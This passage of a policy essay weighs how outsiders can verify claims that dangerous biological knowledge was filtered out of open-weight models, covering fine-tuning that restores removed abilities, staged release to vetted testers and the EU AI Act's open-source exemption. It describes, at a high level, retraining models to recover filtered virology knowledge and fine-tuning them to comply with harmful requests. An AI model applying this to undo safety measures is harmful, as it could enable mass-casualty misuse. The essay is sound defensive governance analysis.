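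They also found that simple probes could extract some information about viruses from the model before any fine-tuning. Evo 2's poor initial predictions had therefore made the filter look more effective than it was. These results show that the model regained particular knowledge. They don't show that it had become a practical weapon, because predicting a sequence is still far from designing a working virus.

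UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing such models. The institute tested filtering on protein models and found it effective but not necessarily durable. In the underlying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored almost all the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing. A developer that relies on filtering to justify publishing the virology model should therefore state how much computing recovery would take at that model's size.

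### Publishing the data as well

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call a model "open source" when its developer has published only the weights. Each additional item the developer publishes makes possible another check on a claim that a capability has been removed.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can test | What they must still take on trust |
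|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absence and durability | How the developer trained the model |
| Weights and an unfiltered comparison model | How much the filter reduced the ability | That the two models differ only in the filter |
| Weights and training data | Whether hazardous documents survived the filter | That the model trained on this data and no other |
| Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Whether repeating parts of the training gives nearly the same weights | That the developer did not hide a few extra documents |

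Evo 2's developers published their training data, so anyone can search it for viruses that should not be there. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a similar check on the training data for gpt-oss.

A published filter would also help people restore the ability, because they could run it on a public web archive and keep the documents it rejected. It would be safer to publish the weights and let a few trusted testers examine the filter and the data.

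### Whether release is the best evidence

A developer that publishes its weights cannot choose who tests them. If the virology developer had used unlearning and called it filtering, someone would probably restore the ability soon after release. A developer that knew this would hesitate to publish, so releasing the weights is some evidence for the claim even before anyone tests the model.

But developers also release models for reasons unrelated to capability removal. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that four outside organizations tested the model and that the company fine-tuned versions of it to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It did not claim to have removed dangerous knowledge,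 and it described data filtering as an open research question. A release like this shows that the developer considers the model safe enough to publish, perhaps because it is no more capable than models people can already download.

Developers may also publish only the models they expect to pass. The virology developer could release a small model that withstands retraining and keep its flagship private, while advertising the same filter for both. Outside tests would support the claim about the small model, but the flagship might have learned the material from other data or be able to infer it from general knowledge.

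The most serious objection is that nobody can undo a release. OpenAI acknowledged that once it released gpt-oss, it could not add protections or revoke access if attackers fine-tuned the model for harm. Suppose outsiders take two weeks to restore the virology model's ability, and 5,000 people have downloaded it by then. The developer can correct its announcement and delete the file from its website, but the 5,000 copies remain. If one person shares a retrained copy, others can use it without knowing how to retrain their own.

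If a researcher restores a removed ability, publishing the retrained weights would let others confirm the result but would also distribute the dangerous model. It would be safer to publish the test scores and let a government institute repeat the trial privately.

Releasing the weights is a good test of a claim to have removed something fairly harmless, such as knowledge of a particular novel, but a poor way to discover that a claim about biological weapons is false. Comparing each new model with those already available does not solve this problem. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

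### Giving vetted testers the weights first

A developer can let selected outsiders examine the weights before publishing them. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, which it announced on August 14, 2026. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access first. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, according to KIberblick.

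Gabriel Wagner of the AI safety organization Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as the reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but several of them work for Z.ai. Z.ai was also trying to manage a dangerous ability, not to prove that it had removed one.

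Thinking Machines proposes more gradual stages, starting with limited API access and then fine-tuning on the developer's servers, a service Thinking Machines sells. It would also give vetted researchers access to a model's internal workings. At each stage, the developer can pause or withdraw access if a test goes badly, as long as it has not handed out copies of the weights.

For the virology model, the developer could let two or three independent teams retrain the model on secured machines for a month. The developer and the teams would agree in advance on the training budget and a score that would stop the release, such as 35% on the hazardous-biology test. The teams would also need the right to publish whether the model passed. Otherwise, the developer could keep a failure secret and look for more agreeable testers.

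This arrangement loses some of the advantage of public release, because a few teams will miss attacks that thousands of strangers might find. It also works only if the developer is willing to cancel the launch. But a failed trial would leave no dangerous copies in public hands, so it is the better first test for any ability that could cause mass casualties.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

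To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, change and share the model, so a research-only license would not qualify. The exemption lifts the duty to prepare technical documentation and the duty to prepare information for companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

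The exemption makes less sense for the process claim than for the absence and durability claims, because it removes the duty to describe the filter. The Commission would also have more trouble justifying a request for the filter's details, because it would have to tie the request to some other duty.

This gap may include gpt-oss. OpenAI reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at full speed throughout, that would be

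2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real figure was probably much lower, though any training not included in those hours would add to it. The Apache 2.0 license that OpenAI used allows anyone to use, change and share the model. Unless the Commission designates gpt-oss as a systemic-risk model, OpenAI probably does not have to document its biology filter for the AI Office.

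Developers of models with systemic risk keep all the documentation duties, however open their models are. According to the Act's explanatory text, transparency and an open license are not sufficient reasons to exempt them, and the rules may be harder to enforce after an open release. These developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. If the virology developer planned to publish such a model, that notice could give the AI Office time to ask for a retraining trial before the first download, although the Office's power to insist on one before launch is disputed.
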